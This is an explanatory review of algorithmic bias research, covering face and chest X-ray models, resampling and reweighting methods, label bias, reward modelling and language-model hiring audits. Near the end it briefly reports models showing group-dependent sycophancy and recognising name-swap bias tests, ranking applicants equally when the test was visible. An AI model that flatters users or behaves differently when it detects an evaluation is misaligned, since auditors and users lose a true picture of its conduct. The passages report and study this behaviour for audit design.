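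### Faces in 2017

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Of the people in IJB-A, a US government test set, 59.4% were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. The researchers therefore built their own set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in this set. A dermatologist supplied the definitive skin-type labels.

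| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall accuracy | 93.7% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Error rate, darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Error rate, darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Error rate, lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Error rate, lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Measuring errors by gender or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's program misclassified 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women. The mix of people in the test set can also hide the problem. With IJB-A's mix of faces and the same error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's overall accuracy would have been nearly 98%.

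The new set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the error rates for this group are uncertain by only 5 or 6 points, far too little to explain the gaps. Photo quality is a bigger concern because the European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which were consistent, and the error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%.

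The study could not establish the cause because the companies did not disclose their training data. Darker skin might not be the whole explanation, since the researchers suggest it may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were less common in the training images. They ran the tests in April and May 2017, so the figures describe the software of that time.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

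Missing a disease can do more harm than wrongly guessing someone's sex. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public chest X-ray collections totalling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. MIMIC-CXR came from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. The models had average AUCs between 0.805 and 0.859, at or near the best published results.

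The researchers then looked at one label, "no finding", which means the image shows none of the listed diseases. They used a single threshold for all patients and measured how often the model gave this label to people who were ill. In the Boston data, it made this error more often for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The error was often even more frequent for patients in two of these groups. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women.

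Group size cannot explain all of this. Women made up nearly half of the patients in the Boston data, and the smallest combined groups did not consistently fare worst. In the NIH data, the models most often missed disease in men and in patients over 80, though the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from that age group. The researchers left out any group with 15 or fewer members.

In most of the data, the groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Random errors would tend to raise both rates, so the models were biased towards labelling these patients "healthy". Yet the same groups often did better on a different measure. Among patients the model labelled "no finding", women were less likely than men to be ill, and younger people less likely than older ones. As with the lender's scores, the groups had different base rates, so the models could not satisfy every measure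 of fairness at once.

### Was the model at fault?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not show what caused the gaps. One possible cause is the single threshold. In the Stanford data, 9% of images from Black women over 40 were labeled "no finding", compared with 21% for Black women under 40. If a model gives younger women higher probabilities of being healthy, more of them will pass a shared threshold, including some who are ill.

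They also object that the test images came from the same records as the training images. Suppose 100 people in a group are ill and doctors missed 20 of them, so the records list those 20 as healthy. A model that detects all 100 appears to raise 20 false alarms, while a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes gets a perfect score. The test could therefore make a biased model look fair, or the reverse. In addition, software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and its "no finding" labels agreed only moderately well with those of radiologists who looked at the images.

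The distinction affects the remedy. Changing the thresholds can help if the groups differ only in age or in how common disease is, but if the labels are wrong for one group, somebody has to label the images again. Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the models were fair. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis* that the original researchers agreed with several of the points in their reply but maintained that the datasets contain biases that need fixing before hospitals use such models.

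Three members of the critics' team and one new colleague then ran the test the team had called for. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained similar models and set the threshold so that 20% of all images showing disease were labelled "no finding". They then resampled the test images so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rate.

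| Share of images with disease that the model labelled "no finding" | White patients | Asian patients | Black patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stanford, original test set | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Stanford, matched test set | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Boston, original test set | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Boston, matched test set | 20% | 19% | 21% |

Matching removed the gap at Stanford and most of it in Boston. Models trained on one hospital's images and tested on the other's showed almost the same gaps as before, which again suggests that the gaps come from the mix of patients in the test set. Asian patients were by far the smallest group in Boston (4% of the images) and had the lowest rate of missed disease there.

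Other gaps remained in the matched sets. Recall for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, was 72% for Black patients and 78% for White patients at Stanford, and 80% and 85% in Boston. The matched results are also less precise than they appear, because resampling repeats images without adding new patients. The margin of error for one of the Black patients' figures still shrank from 4 points to 1.

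Matching patients helps to explain a gap, but the patients a hospital treats are not matched. A Black patient with lung disease in Boston would face the 25% rate, whatever its cause. If the labels are right, the original comparison is the relevant measure of harm under a single threshold.

### Later audits

The labels are still the main weakness. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed about the Stanford images at a similar, low rate in most groups, and concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause of the gaps. But a comparison of their readings cannot detect mistakes that all the radiologists share, which are the kind underdiagnosis would produce.

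In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. On 666 Stanford images, it matched or beat three radiologists at finding disease. But rates of missed disease differed more between groups for the model than for the radiologists, especially between White men and Black women.

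Comparing the model with radiologists on the same images is an advance, but the samples are small. If those 666 images had the same racial mix as the full Stanford collection, only about 36 came from Black patients. The paper's margins of error also look too narrow. For multiple nodules, it reports a gap between women and men of 24.1 points, with an interval from 22.5 to 26.0. That finding has only 102 cases in a Spanish dataset, and an ordinary calculation with so few cases gives a margin of more than 10 points either way.

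*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines rare diseases and small groups together. Its smaller test set, from Vietnam, had 1,500 images and only 56 cases of the five rarest findings, with 3 to 19 of each. One model missed 47% of these cases on average, and 63% in the worst-off age group. The researchers then lowered the thresholds for rare findings without retraining the model, and the rates fell to 27% and 13%. Any ranking score would have stayed the same despite this improvement, because changing the thresholds did not change how the model ranked patients.

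The lower thresholds raised the number of rare-finding alerts from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 images, which a busy radiology department might not tolerate. In the Boston data, with 78,946 test images, the same change still left 74% of rare cases undetected. The 13% figure for the worst-off age group has an interval of 0% to 50%. It is also lower than the average for all patients, which is odd for a worst-off group. This is probably because 69% of the Vietnamese images had no recorded patient age, so those patients were not counted in any age group.

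### Subtypes within a disease

Sometimes the small group is patients with a rare subtype of the disease. A model may find 95% of the cases of a common subtype and 10% of the cases of a rare one. If the rare subtype makes up a tenth of all cases, overall recall is still 86.5%. Giving the subtypes equal weight would lower it to 52.5%, but a hospital can do this only if it knows each test patient's subtype.

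Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*, propose a way round this for cases where only the training data record the subtypes. They train a second model to estimate the probability $q_s(x)$ that a test patient *x* belongs to each subtype *s*, including any subgroups of healthy people. Each subtype of the disease gets a weight $u_s$ that is larger the rarer it is, while healthy subgroups get a weight of 1. The patient's weight is the average of these, using the probabilities:

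$$a_x = \sum_s q_s(x)\,u_s.$$

Weighted recall is the total weight of the cases the model finds, divided by the total weight of all cases. Balanced accuracy calculated with these weights is called predicted-weighted balanced accuracy, or pBA.

In the screening example, weighted recall depends heavily on how well the second model identifies subtypes. If the 90 majority cases and 10 minority cases are treated as two subtypes, each minority case weighs nine times as much as a majority case. The model that finds 81 of the 90 and none of the 10 then has a weighted recall of 45% when the subtypes are known perfectly. If the second model gives true minority cases an average probability of 70% of being in the minority, and the other cases 3.3%, weighted recall is 57%. If it cannot distinguish the subtypes at all, every case gets the same weight and recall returns to 81%.

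Maxson and colleagues tested the new score on two collections of standard datasets, as well as on medical images and hate-speech posts. They merged categories to create a common class and a rare class with known subtypes. Then they compared how strongly the overall score correlated, across datasets, with the model's performance on the largest and smallest rare subtypes. In the larger collection, ordinary balanced accuracy correlated at 0.985 with performance on the largest subtype and 0.789 with performance on the smallest, a gap of 0.196. The new score narrowed the gap to 0.129, and weights based on the true subtypes narrowed it to 0.047.

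So the method recovered less than half of the improvement that true labels would bring. The AUC results were inconclusive. The new score can also be higher than the ordinary one, as it was on X-rays from an Ottawa hospital, where the smaller subtypes were easier to detect. Maxson and colleagues consider this correct, because the aim is to give rare subtypes more influence, not to assume they are hard to detect. The method evaluates a model but does not improve it.

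A more basic problem is that the second model may make the same mistakes as the main model, because the patients the main model misses often look healthy. Anyone the second model takes for healthy gets a weight close to 1, however rare their disease, so the score could overlook some of the failures it is meant to expose. The score also cannot find a subtype that nobody recorded in the training data.

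Extra weight also does not make up for a lack of cases. For the model that finds 81 of the 90 majority cases and 8 of the 10 minority cases, the margin of error on recall is about 6 points. Giving the two groups equal weight roughly doubles it to 13, because half of the result then depends on the 10 minority cases.

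## Does rebalancing or reweighting the data repair the harm?

A better metric can show that a model misses sick people in a small group, but it doesn't make the model find them. To do that, builders usually change the training data or how much each record counts in training. These methods correct different imbalances, and correcting the wrong one may not help the small group.

Random oversampling copies records from a rare category until it is as large as the common one. The table shows how this changes the training data of the hospital that screens 10,000 people, where 1% of both the majority and minority groups are ill.

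| Training data | Sick, majority | Sick, minority | Healthy, majority | Healthy, minority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 8,910 | 990 |
| Balanced by disease | 8,910 | 990 | 8,910 | 990 |
| Balanced by group | 90 | 90 | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| Balanced by both | 8,910 | 8,910 | 8,910 | 8,910 |

Balancing by disease corrects the class imbalance, but the minority still supplies only a tenth of the sick people. The disease raises the blood marker in the majority and lowers it in the minority, so a single coefficient will still have the sign that suits the majority. Balancing by group gives the two patterns equal influence. If they are equally strong, the best single coefficient is about zero, and the marker doesn't help predict the disease in either group. A more flexible model would still have to learn the minority's pattern from repeated copies of the same ten patients.

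Random undersampling discards records from the common category instead. To balance by both disease and group, the hospital would have to keep ten people from each of the four categories and throw away the other 9,960.

### Invented patients and moving weights

SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, corrects class imbalance by inventing cases instead of copying them. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite the 2002 paper that introduced it. The computer picks a case $x_i$ from the rare class, finds its five nearest neighbours in that class, picks one of them, $x_j$, at random, and places a new case somewhere on the line between the two:

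$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i),$$

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one sick patient is 50 years old with a marker reading of 4, and another is 60 with a reading of 6. If λ is 0.3, the new "patient" is 53, has a reading of 4.6, and enters the training data as sick.

SMOTE can go wrong when the rare class includes a small group. If the data contain only five sick minority-group patients, each has at most four sick neighbours from the same group, so at least one of its five nearest sick neighbours comes from the majority group. If the illness raises a marker in one group and lowers it in the other, a synthetic patient halfway between the two can have a normal reading, yet SMOTE labels it sick.

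Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, aims to help whichever group the model currently serves worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train the model to solve

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where θ stands for the model's coefficients, ℓ is the loss and $n_g$ is the number of people in group *g*. This is the clinic's rule of minimising the error of the worse-off group, turned into a training method.

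During training, each group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights add up to 1. The computer measures each group's loss $L_g$ and updates the weights by a rule that *FAST-CAD* (2025), a paper on stroke diagnosis, writes out in full:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

It then adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss, and repeats both steps. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8. With a step size η of 0.1, one update moves the weights to 48.5% and 51.5%. Ten updates would move them to about 35% and 65% if the losses stayed the same, though in practice the second group's loss should fall as its errors get more weight.

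The weights depend on each group's loss, not its size, so a large group with difficult cases can get most of the weight. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a version for multilingual speech recognition, divides each group's loss by the group's current weight plus a constant, so a group that already has a large weight gains weight more slowly.

### What balancing the classes does to probabilities

Making sick people half of the hospital's training data has the same effect as a class weight of 99, which makes a 1% risk look like 50%. In 2022, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* showed this problem in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE all made the model strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome, without raising the AUC. They did improve the balance between missed cases and false alarms,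 but moving the threshold worked about as well.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. One task was to find undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the people had. The table shows the results for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

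| Training data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 |
| Oversampled | 0.83 | 0.162 |
| Undersampled | 0.83 | 0.184 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 |

The oversampled model ranked patients as well as before, but its probabilities were much worse than giving everyone the same 4% risk, which would have a Brier score of about 0.04. Oversampling explains the size of the error. Balancing a 4% outcome should multiply the odds by 24, and the calibration intercept that Andersen and colleagues report for the oversampled model implies a factor of about 26.

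The distortion can also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose a lender knows only that group A defaults 10% of the time and group B 20%. If it balances the classes by weighting defaults 5.7 times as heavily as repayments, as a 15% overall default rate requires, the predictions become 39% and 59%, and the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 20. The ranking is unchanged, so a suitable threshold would give the same decisions. But a lender that set interest rates from these predictions would overcharge both groups, and group B by more.

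Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, partly disagrees about SMOTE. In five datasets, SMOTE raised the average calibration error, the gap between predicted and observed frequencies, only from 0.052 to 0.061, while undersampling raised it to 0.186. Liu tested only models built from decision trees, which may explain why SMOTE's effect was so small. In the heart-disease data of Andersen and colleagues, SMOTE damaged logistic regression about as badly as plain copying did.

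Liu also found that recalibrating the SMOTE models repaired the damage. Holding back 30% of the training data and using it to map the models' outputs to observed frequencies cut the calibration error to 0.021. SMOTE had raised the AUC slightly, from 0.850 to 0.867, but recalibration lowered it to 0.848. Liu did not recalibrate the models trained without SMOTE, so the experiment gives no reason to use SMOTE first.

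### Why SMOTE looks better than it is

Many studies of SMOTE evaluate a model's classifications at a threshold of 0.5. SMOTE inflates the predicted probabilities of a rare outcome, which almost guarantees a better result at that threshold. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 636 combinations of a dataset and a learning method. SMOTE had the better G-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of negative cases classified correctly, in 83.5% of the comparisons. It had the better AUC in only 49.7%, and it made the Brier score worse in 470 of the 636. With two strong learning methods, tuning the threshold gave a better G-mean than SMOTE did.

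The evidence for SMOTE is better with weaker models. In a large 2019 comparison that Intharah and colleagues review, SMOTE raised the average AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881.

Poor practice makes the published benefits of resampling look even larger. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of resampling in full, and in 46 of them the researchers had resampled the data before setting aside the test cases. This puts copies or blends of test patients into the training data, which inflates the model's test results. Researchers checked calibration in only two of the 110 applications.

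Few studies have tested whether SMOTE and similar methods narrow gaps between demographic groups. Intharah and colleagues found five that compared these gaps with and without oversampling, all in health care. Four reported smaller gaps with oversampling, and one had mixed results.

### Where balancing by group worked

Balancing has worked best on data in which a model can use a group trait as a shortcut to the answer. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train models to recognise blond hair. In its 162,770 training images, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can do well on average by treating men as not blond. Sagawa and colleagues divided the photographs into four groups by sex and hair colour. The smallest group contained 1,387 blond men.

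| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal weight for each group | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% |

At first, group DRO did not improve accuracy in the worst group, which was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. The networks were large enough to memorise the training photographs, so every group's training loss fell close to zero and there was almost no difference between groups for reweighting to correct. The method worked only when the researchers prevented memorisation by penalising large coefficients or stopping training early.

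Simpler methods can perform nearly as well as group DRO. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, averaged the worst group's accuracy over four standard datasets, including CelebA. Ordinary training reached 73.5%, discarding data until all groups were equal in size reached 78.8%, and group DRO reached 80.5%. Discarding data to balance only the classes reached 69.6%, which was worse than ordinary training. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help one type of classifier when extreme values are common enough.

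Group labels mattered most for choosing between finished models. When Idrissi and colleagues picked models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, every method's accuracy in the worst group fell by at least 10 points. A company that records no demographic data would have to choose its models by average accuracy.

The choice of which groups to balance also matters. Equalising only the numbers of men and women would still leave 24% of the women and 2% of the men blond, so the shortcut would remain. Balancing all four combinations of sex and hair colour removes it, but worsens calibration by different amounts for each sex, because it multiplies the odds of blond hair by about 48 for men and 3 for women. If the model can recognise sex, a man whose photograph suggests a 5% chance of blond hair gets a score of 72%, and a woman with the same chance gets 14%.

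Balancing the data to remove a correlation may be acceptable when the correlation is an accident of who appears in a photo collection. It would be a mistake in a hospital where one group really gets a disease less often, because balancing would remove information that doctors need.

### Missing people and wrong labels

A group can also do badly because its labels are wrong, and the usual remedies do not correct labels. In 2025, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, by Ceccon and colleagues, compared the damage from missing people with the damage from wrong labels. The researchers tested eight combinations of dataset and protected characteristic, drawn from seven datasets. In some experiments they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept everyone but changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, as happens when doctors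 fail to diagnose sick people. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

The table gives the gap in recall between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The last column shows how well the other features predict a person's group.

| Data and disadvantaged group | No change | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | AUC for predicting the group |
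|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Reoffending, African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rates, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, non-White people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
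| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, very dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

A chest X-ray model trained without any women's X-rays had a recall gap of 0.06. When women were included but all their positive labels were flipped, the gap was 0.48. These are both extremes and may not be comparable, but flipping 20% of the labels did at least as much damage as removing the whole group in every comparison.

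The clearest exception is income among women, where removing all the women widened the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, but keeping a fifth of them held it at 0.09. For unmarried people, removal narrowed the gap.

### Why proxies make wrong labels worse

The last column of the table helps to explain why wrong labels did so much more damage in some datasets than in others. Suppose that people with features *x* have the same true probability of disease, *p*(*x*), in both groups, and that the records list a share *f* of the disadvantaged group's sick people as healthy. The probability that someone with those features has a positive label is then

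$$p(x)\,\bigl[1 - f\,P(\text{disadvantaged} \mid x)\bigr].$$

Suppose every patient has a 60% chance of disease, half the patients are women, and 20% of the sick women are wrongly labeled healthy. If the features reveal sex, the model predicts a 60% risk for men and 48% for women, so a 50% threshold flags the men and misses the women. If the features reveal nothing about sex, the model predicts 54% for everyone, and the same threshold flags both groups. If all the sick women are labeled healthy, the model that can infer sex predicts 60% for men and 0% for women, while the model that can't predicts 30% for everyone and misses both groups.

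When the features are weak proxies for group membership, wrong labels can harm both groups, which keeps the gap between them small. In the employment data, where the features reveal little about race, flipping labels lowered recall in both groups. When the researchers removed the strongest proxy features from the income and employment data, wrong labels had less effect on the gap. Even if the gap narrows, a hospital would want to know whether its model now misses more men.

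The formula also shows that oversampling can make predictions worse. Suppose a group makes up 10% of patients, half of its true positives are labelled negative, and no feature identifies its members. The model predicts 57% for patients whose true probability is 60%. If the builders copy the group's records until it makes up half of the data, the model predicts 45%, and a threshold of 50% now misses these patients in both groups. Group DRO has a similar weakness. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that if one group's labels are much noisier than the others', its loss stays high unless the model memorises the noise. Group DRO then keeps shifting weight towards the least reliable labels.

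Ceccon and colleagues suggest that leaving a group out may be better than including it with wrong labels. With 20% of positive labels flipped, omission narrowed the recall gap in six of the eight pairs. This makes sense when the disease looks alike in both groups, because a model can learn it from correctly labelled men and apply it to women. But the evidence is thin, because only one of the six differences, for unmarried people, was larger than its standard deviation, and in that case omission narrowed the gap even with the original labels.

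The "unbiased" test sets in these experiments are also only random samples of the original data. If doctors had already missed disease in women, the original X-ray labels would contain that error, and the starting gap of 0.01 would understate the real one. Most of the datasets are standard benchmarks, some decades old; the income data come from the 1994 US census. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

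### When does a group's share matter?

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. They used chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured pictures of digits. For each trait, they retrained the final layer of a model already trained on a random sample, using eleven datasets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

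In the three real-world datasets, the slope of a group's accuracy against its share of the training data ranged from 0 to 0.14. At the top of that range, accuracy would be 14 percentage points higher with a share of 100% than with none. Changing the share made almost no difference when X-ray patients were grouped by age, but a good deal when skin images were grouped by source. The usual explanations did not consistently predict which groups would gain: how rare a group had been in the original training data, how badly the model had performed on it, and how unbalanced its labels were.

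The researchers propose that balance matters when the model represents the groups differently. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before making its prediction. If images of sick men and sick women produce similar lists, what the model learns from one group applies to the other. For example, a model that separates odd from even digits can ignore whether a digit is red or green, so it needs no red examples to classify red digits. But learning that 3 is odd does not teach it that 7 is odd, and its accuracy on large digits fell sharply when training included few of them.

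Their theorem covers one direction of this claim. Let ε be the largest difference between the groups, among people with the same label, in the probability of any set of these lists. If two models share the same representation and differ only in the final layer, then

$$|\text{Acc}_1(a) - \text{Acc}_2(a)| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}_1 - \text{Acc}_2|,$$

where Acc(*a*) is accuracy in group *a*. If ε is 0.02 and the two models are equally accurate overall, their accuracy in either group can differ by at most 4 points. So when the groups look alike to the model, changing their shares cannot matter much. When ε is 0.5 the bound allows any difference at all, so it does not prove that balance helps groups that look different.

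The bound holds for ordinary accuracy only if the outcome is also equally common in both groups. Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B are sick, and the groups are equal in size. A model that labels everyone sick and one that labels everyone healthy are both 50% accurate overall, but in group A the first is 90% accurate and the second 10%, even if ε is zero. The bound holds without this condition for balanced accuracy, which the experiments mostly used.

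The other direction is still a hypothesis, though the evidence for it is encouraging. Groups that the model represented more differently tended to be more sensitive to their share of the data, including when the researchers trained whole models from scratch. The researchers also forced one model to represent groups more alike, which reduced the separation by about 13% and the slope from 0.01 to 0.00. This change is too small to establish whether separation is the cause.

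The main experiments probably understate how much a group's presence in the training data can matter, because the starting model had already been trained on a random mix of people. The effects were larger when training began from scratch. Broad categories such as White and non-White may also hide smaller groups for whom balance matters.

### Reconciling the results

The celebrity photograph and X-ray studies seem to reach opposite conclusions because they changed different things in the data. Sagawa and colleagues broke a link between sex and hair colour that caused the model to make mistakes about blond men. Alloula and colleagues changed how many people came from each group, which helps only if the model needs to learn something different about each group. When they trained two large radiology models, balancing the data by the angle or type of X-ray raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points, while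 balancing by gender or race made hardly any difference.

This also fits the X-ray results of Ceccon and colleagues. A patient's sex could be predicted almost perfectly from the images, yet a disease model trained without women still worked nearly as well on them. A disease model may make little use of sex even when a separate model can detect it in the same images. To predict whether balancing the data will help, a builder should therefore examine the disease model's own representation, not just test whether sex can be predicted from the images.

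Balancing the data by group seems most likely to help when a shortcut in the training data fails for some people, or when the same disease looks different in different groups. Both cases require accurate labels for the smaller group. If a hospital can afford careful diagnoses for only 60 more minority patients, Ceccon and colleagues would have it test the model on those patients before adding them to the training data. The test could at least show whether the hospital has a problem that more data might fix.

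## Do language models show the same problems?

Some lenders and employers now give applications to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It processes an application as text instead of as a row of features, and it usually hasn't been trained on loan defaults or job performance. But its makers still choose what to reward, and race can still affect its answers through other details in the application. Analysts also ask language models to write risk-prediction code, and the model may then end up choosing the target.

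### One score for all raters

After the first stage of training, makers usually train a language model further on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The makers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The standard method, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out in full, assumes that a rater's choice between answers X and Y depends only on the difference between their scores:

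$$P(X \succ Y) = \sigma(r_X - r_Y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_X-r_Y)}}.$$

The loss on each comparison is

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l),$$

where *w* is the answer the rater picked and *l* is the other one. This is called the Bradley–Terry loss. It is the ordinary logarithmic loss for a yes-or-no prediction, applied to the question of which answer a rater will pick.

Suppose 100 raters compare X and Y, and 80 of them pick X. If Δ is the difference between the scores, the total loss is

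$$-80\log\sigma(\Delta) - 20\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr),$$

which is smallest when σ(Δ) is 0.8. X then scores log 4, or about 1.39, more than Y. The result would be the same if all 100 raters were slightly torn and each had an 80% chance of picking X. It would also be the same if 80 people always preferred X and the other 20, perhaps members of a religious minority, always found it offensive. The scores record the 80% but cannot show whether a minority consistently disagrees.

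The next step, training the language model on the score, can lose even the 80%. A model trained only to maximise the score would always answer X. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, and the best policy under that penalty multiplies the original odds of X against Y by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If the two answers started out equally likely, the model answers Y 20% of the time when β is 1, but only about once in a million times when β is 0.1. The clinic that minimised absolute error similarly ignored its ten patients. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) notes that developers often settle disagreements even earlier, by majority vote or averaging, which can erase minority views before training starts.

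Switching to a different reward model may not help the groups whose opinions the current one matches worst. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) measured how well reward models matched the opinions of different demographic groups. The overall match depended more on the model than on the group, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

### Keeping preferences apart

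One way to keep the minority visible is to give each rater a separate reward function. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this by fitting a few shared functions $V_k$ and mixing them differently for each rater *n*:

$$r_n = \sum_k w_{nk}V_k,$$

where each rater's weights add up to 1. In the example, one function could favour X and another Y, with 80 raters close to the first and 20 close to the second. The makers need to record who made each choice, and they need enough choices from each person to estimate the weights.

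Other methods estimate both the average opinion of an answer and how much opinions vary. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling every average and every spread would not change the probability of any choice. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds rough quality labels, such as "good", "normal" and "bad". Existing preference data rarely include these labels, so the paper uses other models to supply them cheaply.

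Once the preferences are separate, someone has to decide how much each group counts, and more preference data would not show which weighting is right. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tests weighting groups by size, equally, and inversely to size. With groups of 80% and 20%, the smaller group would get 20%, 50% or 80% of the weight.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) found that training models to match particular groups improved the match more for some groups than for others, even with the same amount of data and training. The training also changed the models' sycophancy, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in different ways for different groups. The training data kept only the most popular option within each group, so it left out the choices of even a large minority, just as the 20 raters' choices were left out.

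### Names and dialect

Redundant encoding is harder to avoid in text than in a loan file, because a name, an address or a way of writing can reveal someone's race or sex. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models, of which GPT-4 was the newest. They showed the models tweets in African American English and Standard American English without mentioning race. Some tweets were translated from one dialect to the other, so only the dialect differed between those versions.

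In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. Among defendants described as guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of the others. Training on human preferences had made the models' direct statements about African Americans much more favourable but had no clear effect on their associations with the dialect.

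Those models are now out of date, and newer ones show little bias against Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. This is good evidence about the later models but weak evidence of a trend, because only one model was from 2023.

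In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) extended the test to lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least as large as any they found for race or ethnicity.

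Language models can identify a simple name swap as a bias test. When four identical applications appeared together under different names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore also hid the comparison among applicants of varying quality, which reduced that figure to 2%. They still found no significant gap. However, they used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, so they could have missed a bias that appears only in certain kinds of application.

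Two studies from November 2026 suggest that bias tests can miss problems when they rely on averages or names. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average bias when models had a clear job description. But one model gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names.

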